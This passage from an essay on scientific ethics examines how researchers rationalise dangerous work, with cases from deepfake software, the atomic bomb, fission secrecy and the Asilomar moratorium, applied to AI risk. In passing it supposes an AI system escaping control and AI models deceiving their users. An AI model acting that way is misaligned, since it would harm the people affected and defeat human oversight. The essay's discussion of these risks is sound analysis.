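The effect may also be smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found that people settled less often when they knew their side first. But the difference was much smaller, and their statistical analysis supported no effect more strongly than an effect, though they still consider the replication successful. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a different experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and found that people leaned,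 if anything, slightly the other way.

The remedy is also less reliable than the table suggests. In *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, Landeo (2014) reviews the research and concludes that self-serving bias generally survives both experience and attempts to correct it. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested 468 law students and found that listing weaknesses reduced bias in their predictions of the award but not in their opinions of what would be fair.

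In dangerous research, estimating the chance of a catastrophe is like predicting the award, while deciding whether anyone may impose that risk on other people is like judging what is fair. A researcher who lists the weaknesses in his case may estimate the risk better and still be too ready to find it acceptable.

Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which the same exercise failed with practising lawyers working on real cases. The lawyers may have had too much invested in their cases. If so, the exercise will probably help a student choosing a thesis topic more than a scientist who has spent twenty years on a problem.

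### Preferring not to know

People can also protect a convenient belief by not looking for evidence. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin showed how this might work. He compared people who care about a harm for its own sake with people who mainly want to please themselves but won't break a moral rule.

Suppose that a project is worth 10 to a scientist, that the harm it might do counts for 100, and that the chance of harm is 5%. A free test would show for certain whether the project is harmful. A scientist who cares about the harm itself values going ahead without the test at:

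10 − (5% × 100) = 5

If she takes the test, she has a 95% chance of learning that the project is safe and gaining 10. If she learns that it isn't safe, she drops it and gains nothing. On average she gains 9.5, so she takes the test.

A second scientist cares only about the 10 she gains from doing the project, but her rule forbids any project with more than a 10% chance of harm. If the chance is 5%, the rule already allows the project, so she would rather not take the test. She gets the full 10 without it and an average of only 9.5 with it. If the chance were 20%, she would want the test, because it would give her an 80% chance of being allowed to go ahead.

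Both scientists go ahead when the chance of harm is 10% or less, so they behave identically when neither can learn anything more. They differ only in when they look for evidence. The second scientist calls for more research when the evidence goes against her project and loses interest once it is favourable. Rabin points out that this depends on her not noticing what she is doing, or not minding. If she also holds herself responsible for how she gathers evidence, she will behave much more like the first.

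### Whose responsibility is it?

A scientist can accept that harm is likely and still feel that it has little to do with him. The psychologist Albert Bandura described eight ways that people avoid condemning themselves for harmful conduct, and he called this moral disengagement. Two of them, blaming the victims and dehumanizing them, barely apply to most research, because its victims are usually unknown. The other six resemble things that scientists often say or do.

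| Mechanism | An example | When it would be a fair point |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | AI will help to cure diseases | The benefit is likely and can't wait for safer methods |
| Euphemistic labelling | Calling the atomic bomb "the gadget" | The new name hides nothing that matters |
| Advantageous comparison | Our rivals are more reckless | The rivals would otherwise do the work |
| Displacing responsibility | The government decides how to use a weapon | The government understands the risk and is free to refuse |
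| Diffusing responsibility | Everyone in the field contributes, so nobody can stop it alone | One person's refusal really would change nothing |
| Disregarding consequences | Bengio's "looking the other way" | The evidence of harm really is weak |

Scientists displace responsibility when they say it lies with the government, and diffuse it when they say it lies with everyone. Saying that it lies with users is harder to classify. This resembles displacement, except that users have no authority over the scientist and usually come after the work is done.

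Each of these statements is sometimes correct, so its presence on the list doesn't show that it is an excuse. Elected governments do have authority over weapons, and some rivals are more reckless. Even "the gadget" had an innocent use, since people on a secret project needed something to call the bomb. Whether a statement is a good reason depends on the facts in the last column, and a scientist who has never checked them is probably using it as an excuse.

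### The deepfake developers

In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) report hearing many of these arguments from people whose software was already doing harm. They interviewed eleven people involved with a free program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. The project's leaders publicly opposed such uses.

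Many of the interviewees thought deepfakes were inevitable. The original face-swapping method was already circulating widely, so they believed stopping their work would only delay things. "This genie's out of the bottle," one said. When the interviewer raised the likelihood that someone had used the program to try to influence an election, a leader replied that those people would otherwise have found another app.

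Others said the users were responsible. One compared the developers to makers of paint and canvas, whom nobody blames for an offensive picture. Leaders also said they could not control the program because its open-source licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, but they had chosen that licence themselves.

Some interviewees argued that spreading deepfakes would protect the public, because people would learn not to trust videos. Others were reassured that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, because the effort deterred some bad actors. These were different people, so no one necessarily contradicted himself, but within one small community people cited both the spread of deepfakes and the difficulty of making them as reasons not to worry.

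The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography, but many participants saw no point in one that any good programmer could remove. One participant thought it would still stop a lot of people, because those who wanted to make such videos mostly cared about the result, not how the software worked. The leaders already accepted another imperfect obstacle when they banned people who asked for help with pornography, even though those people could still use the program. Their better argument against the filter was that users would move to a copy of the program with no filter and no rules.

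One leader behaved rather like Rabin's second scientist. Crash reports sometimes showed that people were using his software for pornography. "I try not to read what those are," he said, because he needed the reports to improve the program and couldn't stop those people anyway.

The interviewees were all men who answered a message on the project's chat server, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from them to other open-source projects. The interviews also cannot show whether any of the men believed in inevitability before joining or only afterwards. But they do show that people use these arguments even when no war, government order or race between large companies prompts them.

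In 2026, employees of AI companies also appealed to inevitability in resignation posts and comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, though they were more likely to blame competition than users. Employees may have less freedom to speak, however, so one who says nothing about the risks may still have thought about them a great deal. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the unintended consequences of their research, cites earlier work showing that employers' power over programmers can prevent them from discussing ethical problems.

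### Four tests

A researcher can write down in advance what would make him stop, show it to someone else, and later see whether he kept to it. Rabin recommends getting people to think through their principles before they know where their interests lie, because they can't always undo those judgments afterwards. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

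Joseph Rotblat came close to passing this test, since he asked to leave the bomb project once his reason for joining it was gone. But the evidence that he set this condition in advance is his own much later account, and a dated note would have been much stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that companies could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", but he did not set a condition of this kind, because nobody can tell when that time is up.

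Another sign of rationalization is a justification that changes while the conduct stays the same, as happened at Los Alamos after Germany's defeat. Andrei Sakharov does better by this measure, because his belief in a balance of power remained his reason even while he campaigned against nuclear tests. But a reason can also last for decades because its holder would not let any event count against it. And people who learn more should sometimes find better reasons for what they already do. A change is most suspicious when the old reason has collapsed and the person carries on without pausing.

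A researcher can also ask whether they would accept the same argument from a rival. One of the deepfake creators called a competing project "unprofessional" because it promoted pornography made without consent. Yet if "they would only use another app" excuses one project, it also excuses the competing one. The developers could fairly reply that they blame the competitor for encouraging abuse, not for writing the software. But they would then be conceding that a developer's conduct matters even when users have other apps.

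Some experimental evidence supports switching sides in this way. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment judged the methods of a study more harshly when its result went against them. Telling them to be objective made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they had to consider how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result.

Finally, a researcher can find out what people without a stake in the work conclude. In the forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than superforecasters did. If the experts had been talking themselves out of worrying, they should have given lower estimates than these outsiders with good judgment.

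This result counts against the idea that AI experts in general play down the risk to protect their work. But some of those experts may have gone into the field because they were worried, and the superforecasters knew less about AI. Disinterested experts are hard to find in any technical field, since the people who understand the work best have usually spent years doing it. The comparison also doesn't cover judgments about whether the risk is worth taking, and the law students' bias was hardest to remove from judgments of that kind.

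### Critics have motives too

The heavy caffeine consumers in Kunda's study had a motive to doubt the article, but the article could still have been wrong. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. If a researcher wants to believe that his work is safe, other people should give his confidence less weight but still examine his argument. Whether an applicant is replaceable, for example, depends on who else would take the job, not on his motives.

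People who warn of danger can be biased in the same way. In the experiment about caffeine and disease, some participants instead read that caffeine slowed the disease, and those who consumed little caffeine found fault with the study. Safety researchers and campaigners would lose funding and influence if AI turned out to be harmless, so they may be too quick to accept evidence of harm.

Those who resign also have a motive to believe the danger is serious. Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic when he left, and if the danger is small, he gave them up for nothing. Kunda describes how people who fear they have acted foolishly look for beliefs that would make their actions sensible. By Coxon's account, he was alarmed before he resigned, so giving up the shares can't have caused his alarm, but it could make him slower to change his mind. Kahan warns that anyone who studies these biases and sees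 motivated reasoning only in their opponents is probably engaged in it themselves.

A good reason and a self-interested motive can exist together. Someone might join an AI safety team mainly because the problems are fascinating, but cite the risk of extinction because it sounds better. That would be a rationalization, but if the work reduces the risk, it is just as useful as if they had joined out of fear.

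## Can the value of knowledge justify a risk to others?

A researcher may recognize that he works mainly out of curiosity and see nothing wrong with that, since knowledge may be worth some risk. In his 1954 testimony, Oppenheimer described how scientists behave when they see something technically sweet. In 1945, he had defended the belief behind that behavior, that knowledge has intrinsic value.

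### Oppenheimer's farewell to Los Alamos

On 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer gave a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which the laboratory published in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He listed the reasons people had given for working on the bomb. At first they had feared that the enemy would get it before them. Some were curious, he said, "and rightly so". Others thought the world ought to know what was possible, or that the bomb was least likely to lead to disaster if Americans developed it. Oppenheimer thought he had given all these reasons himself at one time or another.

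Robert Oppenheimer said the real reason the Los Alamos scientists built the atomic bomb was that the work was "an organic necessity". He said scientists believe "it is good to find out how the world works" and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. He thought nobody could be a scientist without believing that knowledge has "intrinsic value to humanity" and being "willing to take the consequences".

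Knowledge has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Intrinsic motivation is different because it concerns why a person does the work. A problem can be technically sweet even if the solution is hardly worth knowing. At Los Alamos, Stanley Frankel was absorbed in printing tables of arctangents, although the laboratory already had such tables.

Oppenheimer made his case less than three months after Hiroshima, and he criticised people who called the bomb just another weapon. But he also said that atomic weapons involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel he or his colleagues had learned very much, in a deep sense, from the work. If so, the value of knowledge was a poor reason to build the bomb. The project mainly produced power, and it is much harder to show that more power is always good than that more knowledge is.

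Oppenheimer seems to have seen the difference. In the same speech, the last of his four suggested points for an international agreement was that nobody should make bombs. A person can consistently believe that it is good to understand the atomic nucleus and bad to build weapons with that understanding.

### Uses that nobody foresees

Marie Curie defended pure research in a 1921 lecture that Thomas Douglas (2014) quotes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. She said that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. She concluded that scientists must do their work "for itself, for the beauty of science", and that benefits might follow. On this view, a scientist who stops for fear of misuse may give up benefits that nobody has yet imagined.

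Unforeseen uses can also be harmful, so Curie's argument works only if the good ones usually outweigh the bad. That may be true of science as a whole, but it is weak evidence about a project whose worst use is already obvious. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, compares such a project to a government selling weapons to rebels in a civil war. The government can't know everything the rebels will do with the weapons, but few people would say it may therefore ignore how they might use them.

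He also considers the objection that scientists would spend too much time predicting how others will use their results. A specialist agency could do much of that work, and simple rules of thumb would often be enough. One such rule is that research with obvious military uses is more likely than other research to end up in weapons.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines researchers finding that cooking the right combination of broccoli, bananas and bluefish causes an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. Even devoted believers in free inquiry might agree that nobody should do this research, but would add that the consequences of almost all real research are unpredictable.

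The consequences of AI research have become easier to foresee. When Yoshua Bengio began studying neural networks in 1986, their uses were about as hard to predict as those of radium. Today many of the people who build the most powerful systems say publicly what could go wrong, so they can no longer justify the risk by saying they didn't know about it.

### Finding a weakness before an enemy does

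People who avoid dangerous knowledge may also fail to learn how to protect themselves. The MIT mathematician Shafi Goldwasser made this argument about cryptography in December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the search for it.

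She supports the first, because engineers may need time to repair their systems before attackers learn how to break them. She opposes the second, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She also argues that people should trust an encryption system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, so somebody has to make those attempts.

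Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern public cryptography, had a similar dispute with the National Security Agency in the 1970s. The agency feared that open research would hamper its intelligence work. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, Hellman replied that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. He had also tried to avoid the topics that most worried the agency, but its staff would not tell him what they were. The magazine concludes that both sides' concerns proved right.

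Goldwasser's argument fits cryptography unusually well. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that seem hard to solve, but basically none has been proved hard in the relevant way, as benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. Any weakness in a system exists whether or not anybody looks for it. A friendly researcher who finds it first gives the defenders a head start, as long as the finding doesn't leak.

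By contrast, physicists who design a new bomb, or engineers who train a more powerful AI system, create a danger that did not exist before. If they argue that a rival would create it anyway (the replaceability argument), they need evidence about the rival. Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. That is a reason to check her argument, though it seems sound for the case she discusses.

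Goldwasser defends the freedom to search but accepts limits on sharing the results. Oppenheimer, by contrast, told the Los Alamos scientists that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is", and that a scientist must value sharing knowledge with anyone who is interested.

### No exemption for scientists

After the war some scientists claimed much more freedom than this. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that artificial limits on the subject matter of science were "unthinkable". He thought knowledge was so valuable that society should release scientists from other responsibilities while they pursued it.

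In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) replies that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without realising it when they should have. For example, a landowner might set fire to a dry field to clear the brush, and the fire might spread. He was reckless if he knew this could happen and didn't care, and negligent if it happened because he never thought about controlling the fire.

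By these definitions, scientists who never ask what their work might do could be accused of negligence. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and carries on is aware of the risk, so he is reckless unless something justifies taking it.

Knowledge cannot justify every risk, because nobody thinks it overrides everything else. Heather Douglas points out that controlled experiments on people might be the only way to fully understand how some chemicals affect the body, but parents would not volunteer their children for them. Thomas Douglas adds that if knowledge always came first, governments should fund hospitals and schools only as far as they help science. Carnegie Council's review *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2002) quotes Kitcher as saying he had looked for a way to show that truth is worth more than other goods and had "come up empty".

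Some jobs excuse people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, because uncovering them is the job of the police and prosecutors. Scientists sometimes assume that they are excused in a similar way. In 1979 the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin wrote that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for "politicians, engineers and technologists".

Heather Douglas says that nobody currently takes on scientists' moral responsibility for the risks of their work. The scientists may be the only people who understand what a new experiment could do, and they make many important choices while the work is under way. To take over the responsibility completely, outsiders would need to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. Scientists who want to be free of this responsibility would therefore have to give up most of their independence.

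Her best example is from Los Alamos. Before the Trinity test, some people worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that this was impossible. Outsiders could hardly have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out. Bethe's work also shows that caution can require more research, which in this case he could do on paper.

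The duty not to be reckless leaves open how much risk is reasonable. Heather Douglas thinks most research should continue, and a capabilities researcher could accept everything she says and still argue that the benefits of AI justify the danger. But the researcher would have to make that case, because being a scientist would not be enough to justify the risk.

### Kitcher's limit, and his doubts about enforcing it

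Defenders of free inquiry often rely on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Kitcher points out that Mill defended people's freedom to pursue their own good in their own way, provided they don't deprive others of the same freedom. If a line of research is likely to deprive others of that freedom, Mill's principles count against it.

Kitcher has in mind research into whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain roles. Suppose the evidence is unclear, and a careful reader would give the claim about a 50% chance of being true, but people influenced by old prejudices treat it as almost certain. Members of the group being studied then lose respect and public support. Evidence of equality would not help them nearly as much, because the prejudice would largely remain. On average, the research harms people who are already worse off, so Kitcher thinks scientists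 should not do it.

One objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that they challenged what nearly everyone in their societies believed, so the public was biased against their conclusions. Researchers who claim to have found natural inequalities may be defying their colleagues, but many people outside universities are already inclined to agree with them.

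Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban, because people would suspect the government of hiding an unpleasant truth and the prejudice might become stronger. He thinks withdrawing public money would probably backfire in the same way. He also doubts that scientists would stop voluntarily, because those attracted to the research would find reasons to reject his argument. They might admit that earlier studies were poor but insist that their new method was better.

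Kitcher therefore has a good argument against the research but no reliable way to prevent it. *Two Millian Arguments* suggests that the kind of open criticism the philosopher Helen Longino recommends could solve his problem without restricting anyone.

Criticism may work when the harm comes from a false belief, but it cannot recall a virus or an AI system that has escaped control. A ban also makes more sense here, because public suspicion of a government cover-up does not make a virus deadlier. However, Kitcher's doubt about voluntary restraint applies just as strongly. The people most eager to work on a dangerous problem are likely to be those who think the danger is small, and if each can act alone, the most optimistic of them will decide whether everyone faces the risk.

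### Who enjoys the discovery and who bears the risk

Oppenheimer said that scientists must be willing to take the consequences, but they can accept consequences only for themselves. Researchers get the pleasure of discovery and most of the credit, while the risk may fall on people who have never heard of the research and had no say in it.

Heather Douglas compares two drivers who speed through a city, one to take a badly injured person to hospital and the other for fun. Both put pedestrians in the same danger, but only the first has a good reason. The pleasure of solving a technically sweet problem is like the second driver's fun. Only what other people gain from a project, including the knowledge itself, can justify it.

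Sharing a risk does not give researchers the right to impose it on others. AI researchers might defend their work by saying that a catastrophe would kill them too, and this may show that they sincerely believe the risk is worth taking. But a reckless driver can also die in the crash, and he still has no right to endanger pedestrians.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, and society accepts the danger because most people benefit from roads and the same public rules apply to everybody. Restraint can also harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that faster research might have found.

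Those people can at least have a say in the decision. In his speech Oppenheimer objected to his own government's claim to sole responsibility for atomic weapons, because Americans were 140 million people in a world of two billion. The employees of a few AI companies are a far smaller group. Kitcher's ideal is "well-ordered science". Longino (2002) describes it in *Science and the Common Good* as research whose agenda and applications are under public control, guided by democratic deliberation.

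Public control has its own difficulties. Voters may misunderstand the research, one country's voters cannot speak for another's, and future generations have no vote. Voters might also decide to take the risk, but researchers would then have the permission they now assume.

### When nobody would be left to know

Human extinction would destroy what people had learned and remove much of what makes knowledge valuable, because knowledge requires someone to know it. Even someone who cared only about knowledge would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a project that might kill everyone. A machine that outlived humanity might go on learning, but Oppenheimer was defending the value of knowledge to humanity. He ended his speech by reminding his colleagues that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too", and that the value of science must lie "in the world of men".

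A simple calculation shows how much a discovery would have to be worth. Let F be the value of humanity's whole future without the project, K the value the project would add, and p the chance that it causes extinction. Leaving aside other dangers, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × (F + K), while holding back is worth F. Going ahead is better only if:

K > F × p / (1 − p)

If p is 5%, K must be more than a nineteenth of F, so one discovery would have to add over 5% to the value of everything people would otherwise do, enjoy and learn. Very few discoveries could be worth that much, however beautiful they are.

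Some people think advanced AI could be valuable enough to justify a risk to others. If it doubled the value of the future, the formula would favour going ahead at any risk below 50%. But this argument would rest on the benefits of AI, and curiosity would add almost nothing to it. The formula also assumes that the only choice is between going ahead now and never going ahead.

Suppose instead that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. The chance of survival would rise from 95% to 97.5%, so waiting would be better unless the delay destroyed more than about 2.6% of the future's value. Ten years is only 1% of a thousand-year future. People who care mainly about those alive today will consider the delay a greater loss, because some people now living would die during it.

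A project might also protect humanity from another threat, such as a pandemic, and remove more risk than it creates. This is Goldwasser's argument on a much larger scale. It can be a good argument, but it again depends on what people can do with the knowledge.

Extinction also rules out correcting the mistake. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that scientists argue about what to do with a technology only after they have made it work, but they can't have that argument if the technology kills everyone.

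### Which research the value of knowledge can justify

The value of knowledge is a good reason to do research that has no clear way of leading to disaster, even if it has no obvious use. Most science is like this. Kitcher gives the search for the ultimate constituents of matter as a likely example, though he thinks physicists still need to justify ignoring the practical consequences.

The value of knowledge supports research into dangers that already exist. People can learn what they need to fix by looking for a flaw in a widely used encryption system, or by testing how an existing AI model might deceive its users. Researchers may have to delay publishing their findings, but they have little reason to stop the research.

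Research that creates a danger to study it needs a stronger defence. Thomas Douglas discusses experiments that produced bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets, and so perhaps between people. To justify such work, the researchers would have to show that the knowledge was likely to save lives and that they could not get it more safely. An AI company that trains a more powerful model to learn how such models behave is in a similar position, but it also plans to sell the model.

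Interest in a problem is too weak a reason on its own to continue research that could cause extinction. A researcher might still be right to continue if the work would prevent a greater danger, or if its benefits were enormous and could not wait, but neither reason depends on the work being interesting.

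## When have scientists held back from a problem they wanted to solve?

To act on the belief that an interesting problem doesn't justify every risk, scientists have to give up, postpone or hide work they would like to do. A few have done so, and their cases show what they lost and how long their restraint lasted.

### Secrecy about fission

Leo Szilard tried to organise secrecy about nuclear energy years before there was much to hide. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart dates Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to the period after 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike other nuclei, and so on. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British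 physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish. The two men disagreed about secrecy, but both wanted to do the experiments and both did them.

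The crucial question was how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group turned out to be the only other one doing the necessary experiment. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembers telling him that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. In the letter Weart describes, Szilard was more tentative, writing that secrecy might become necessary and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on it. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

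The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still disagreed, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was also working on fission. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along with the attempt.

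Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his two collaborators could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees had proposed. If someone else published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that private copies would be kept from the Germans. A mistaken press report had also led them to believe the Washington group had already announced the crucial result.

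In April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The plan to withhold such results failed because one group refused to join it, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

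The French could have continued their experiments under Szilard's secrecy plan, so curiosity alone does not explain why they refused it. Secrecy threatened their credit and their funding.

American physicists tried again in 1940, with more success. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs so few that a reactor could use it to slow them down. When Szilard asked them to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request, and Fermi agreed.

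German scientists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Secrecy was still incomplete. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, an essential step towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. He promised that the committee would eventually publish the papers it withheld, with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published about fission. The government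 took no part in this, and an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

The two attempts are unusually good to compare because they involved the same discovery and many of the same people, and both plans protected the authors' credit. By the second attempt, the war had changed the scientists' minds. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "on a war basis". The French could also no longer veto the plan, because their country was falling to Germany.

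In both years, though, the physicists held back only their papers and kept working on the problem. They gave up some recognition, which Szilard thought such a sacrifice for young scientists that he suggested paying them extra. The secrecy lasted into the war, and they built the bomb under it.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

A scientist can hold back without waiting for others to agree. After the Second World War, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in a published reply, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that after Hiroshima nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent.

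Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the project. The paper belonged to the government, and he admitted that the company could get it with enough effort. Judged by its direct effects alone, the refusal achieved nothing, but he also sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide what they would do in his place. Jonathan Glover thought this kind of side effect could justify a refusal.

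Wiener gave up little, since he was a famous professor with plenty of other mathematics to do and had already solved the problem in the paper. He gave up more by adding that he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse. Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* describes how Wiener also made national news in January 1947 by cancelling a talk at a military-funded symposium on calculating machines. He stayed away from military research for the rest of his career.

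Wiener didn't want scientists to accept secrecy on the military's terms. He wrote that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate", because scientists who kept the army's secrets would lose all responsibility for their work. In 1940, Breit's committee could have met his condition that he take part in the censorship, but the Manhattan Project could not have done so later.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

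The biologists who held back in the 1970s gave up experiments as well as publications. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the bacteria copied the viral DNA whenever they divided, biologists could use them to clone a gene, or make endless copies of it.

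Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack, and Pollack telephoned Berg in alarm. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Pollack as saying that the experiment would have been "a real disaster" if the virus turned out to cause cancer in people. Bacteria carrying the virus's genes might spread from person to person.

Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg at first dismissed the warning. He changed his mind over the following months as he discussed it with friends and colleagues. Mertz changed hers sooner. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz told Berg she would not do the experiment, and that he suspended the whole line of work that winter. Berg still had the attractive problem of joining DNA from different species in a test tube.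 His group had done this in October 1971, and the work helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980.

Restraint became harder in 1972, when Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered a very easy way to join DNA. One enzyme cut it so that the ends stuck together, and another sealed the joints. In June she used the method to make molecules that combined SV40 with bacterial DNA. When she presented the work that August, someone asked whether she had put the molecules into *E. coli*. She answered that she had destroyed them in a steriliser because of the danger.

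Mertz might have been the first person to clone a gene. Instead, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used her and Davis's method to clone bacterial DNA in March 1973. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to clone DNA from a frog. Morrow didn't tell Berg until the experiment was complete, and Berg was quite upset to have lost priority.

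The replaceability argument was correct about the technique, because cloning arrived within a year or so even though Berg's laboratory held back. But Mertz's refusal did affect which experiment came first. Morrow had watched her abandon her experiment, and in his work with Cohen and Boyer he chose frog DNA rather than a tumour virus, partly because it seemed much less likely to raise safety concerns.

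### The moratorium and Asilomar

Cohen and Boyer's success worried other biologists because it was so easy to repeat. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues, including James Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria.

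According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all scientists observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of them agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The American guidelines that followed in 1976 required airlocks and showers for the most dangerous experiments. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

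The accidents feared at Asilomar did not happen, and within a few years biologists concluded that the dangers were minimal. Berg (1995) admits that the participants had little data to base a decision on. They may have been wise to wait while they knew so little, but the outcome doesn't show that waiting prevented any harm.

Asilomar's critics mostly object to what the organisers left out. David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers omitted this because some participants considered it a question of "rights of free inquiry". Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. The moratorium had restrained scientists who worked openly and mainly feared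 accidents, but did nothing about people who wanted to cause harm.

The organisers also decided who would attend, and they considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the social effects of genetic engineering. Mertz thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited society. Berg had a more self-interested reason for keeping the decision among scientists. *Trust in Science*, a study of similar proposals about gene editing, quotes him as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". It presents the moratorium partly as a way to gain the public's trust, and a short pause could protect both the public and the scientists' freedom to continue.

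Some biologists thought even a short pause was too much. The immunologist Niels Jerne joined the organising committee but took no part in its work, and later told Berg he had been ill. John Tooze, a colleague, thought Jerne also objected on principle because he believed rules should not hamper intellectual curiosity. Watson came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against legal regulation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

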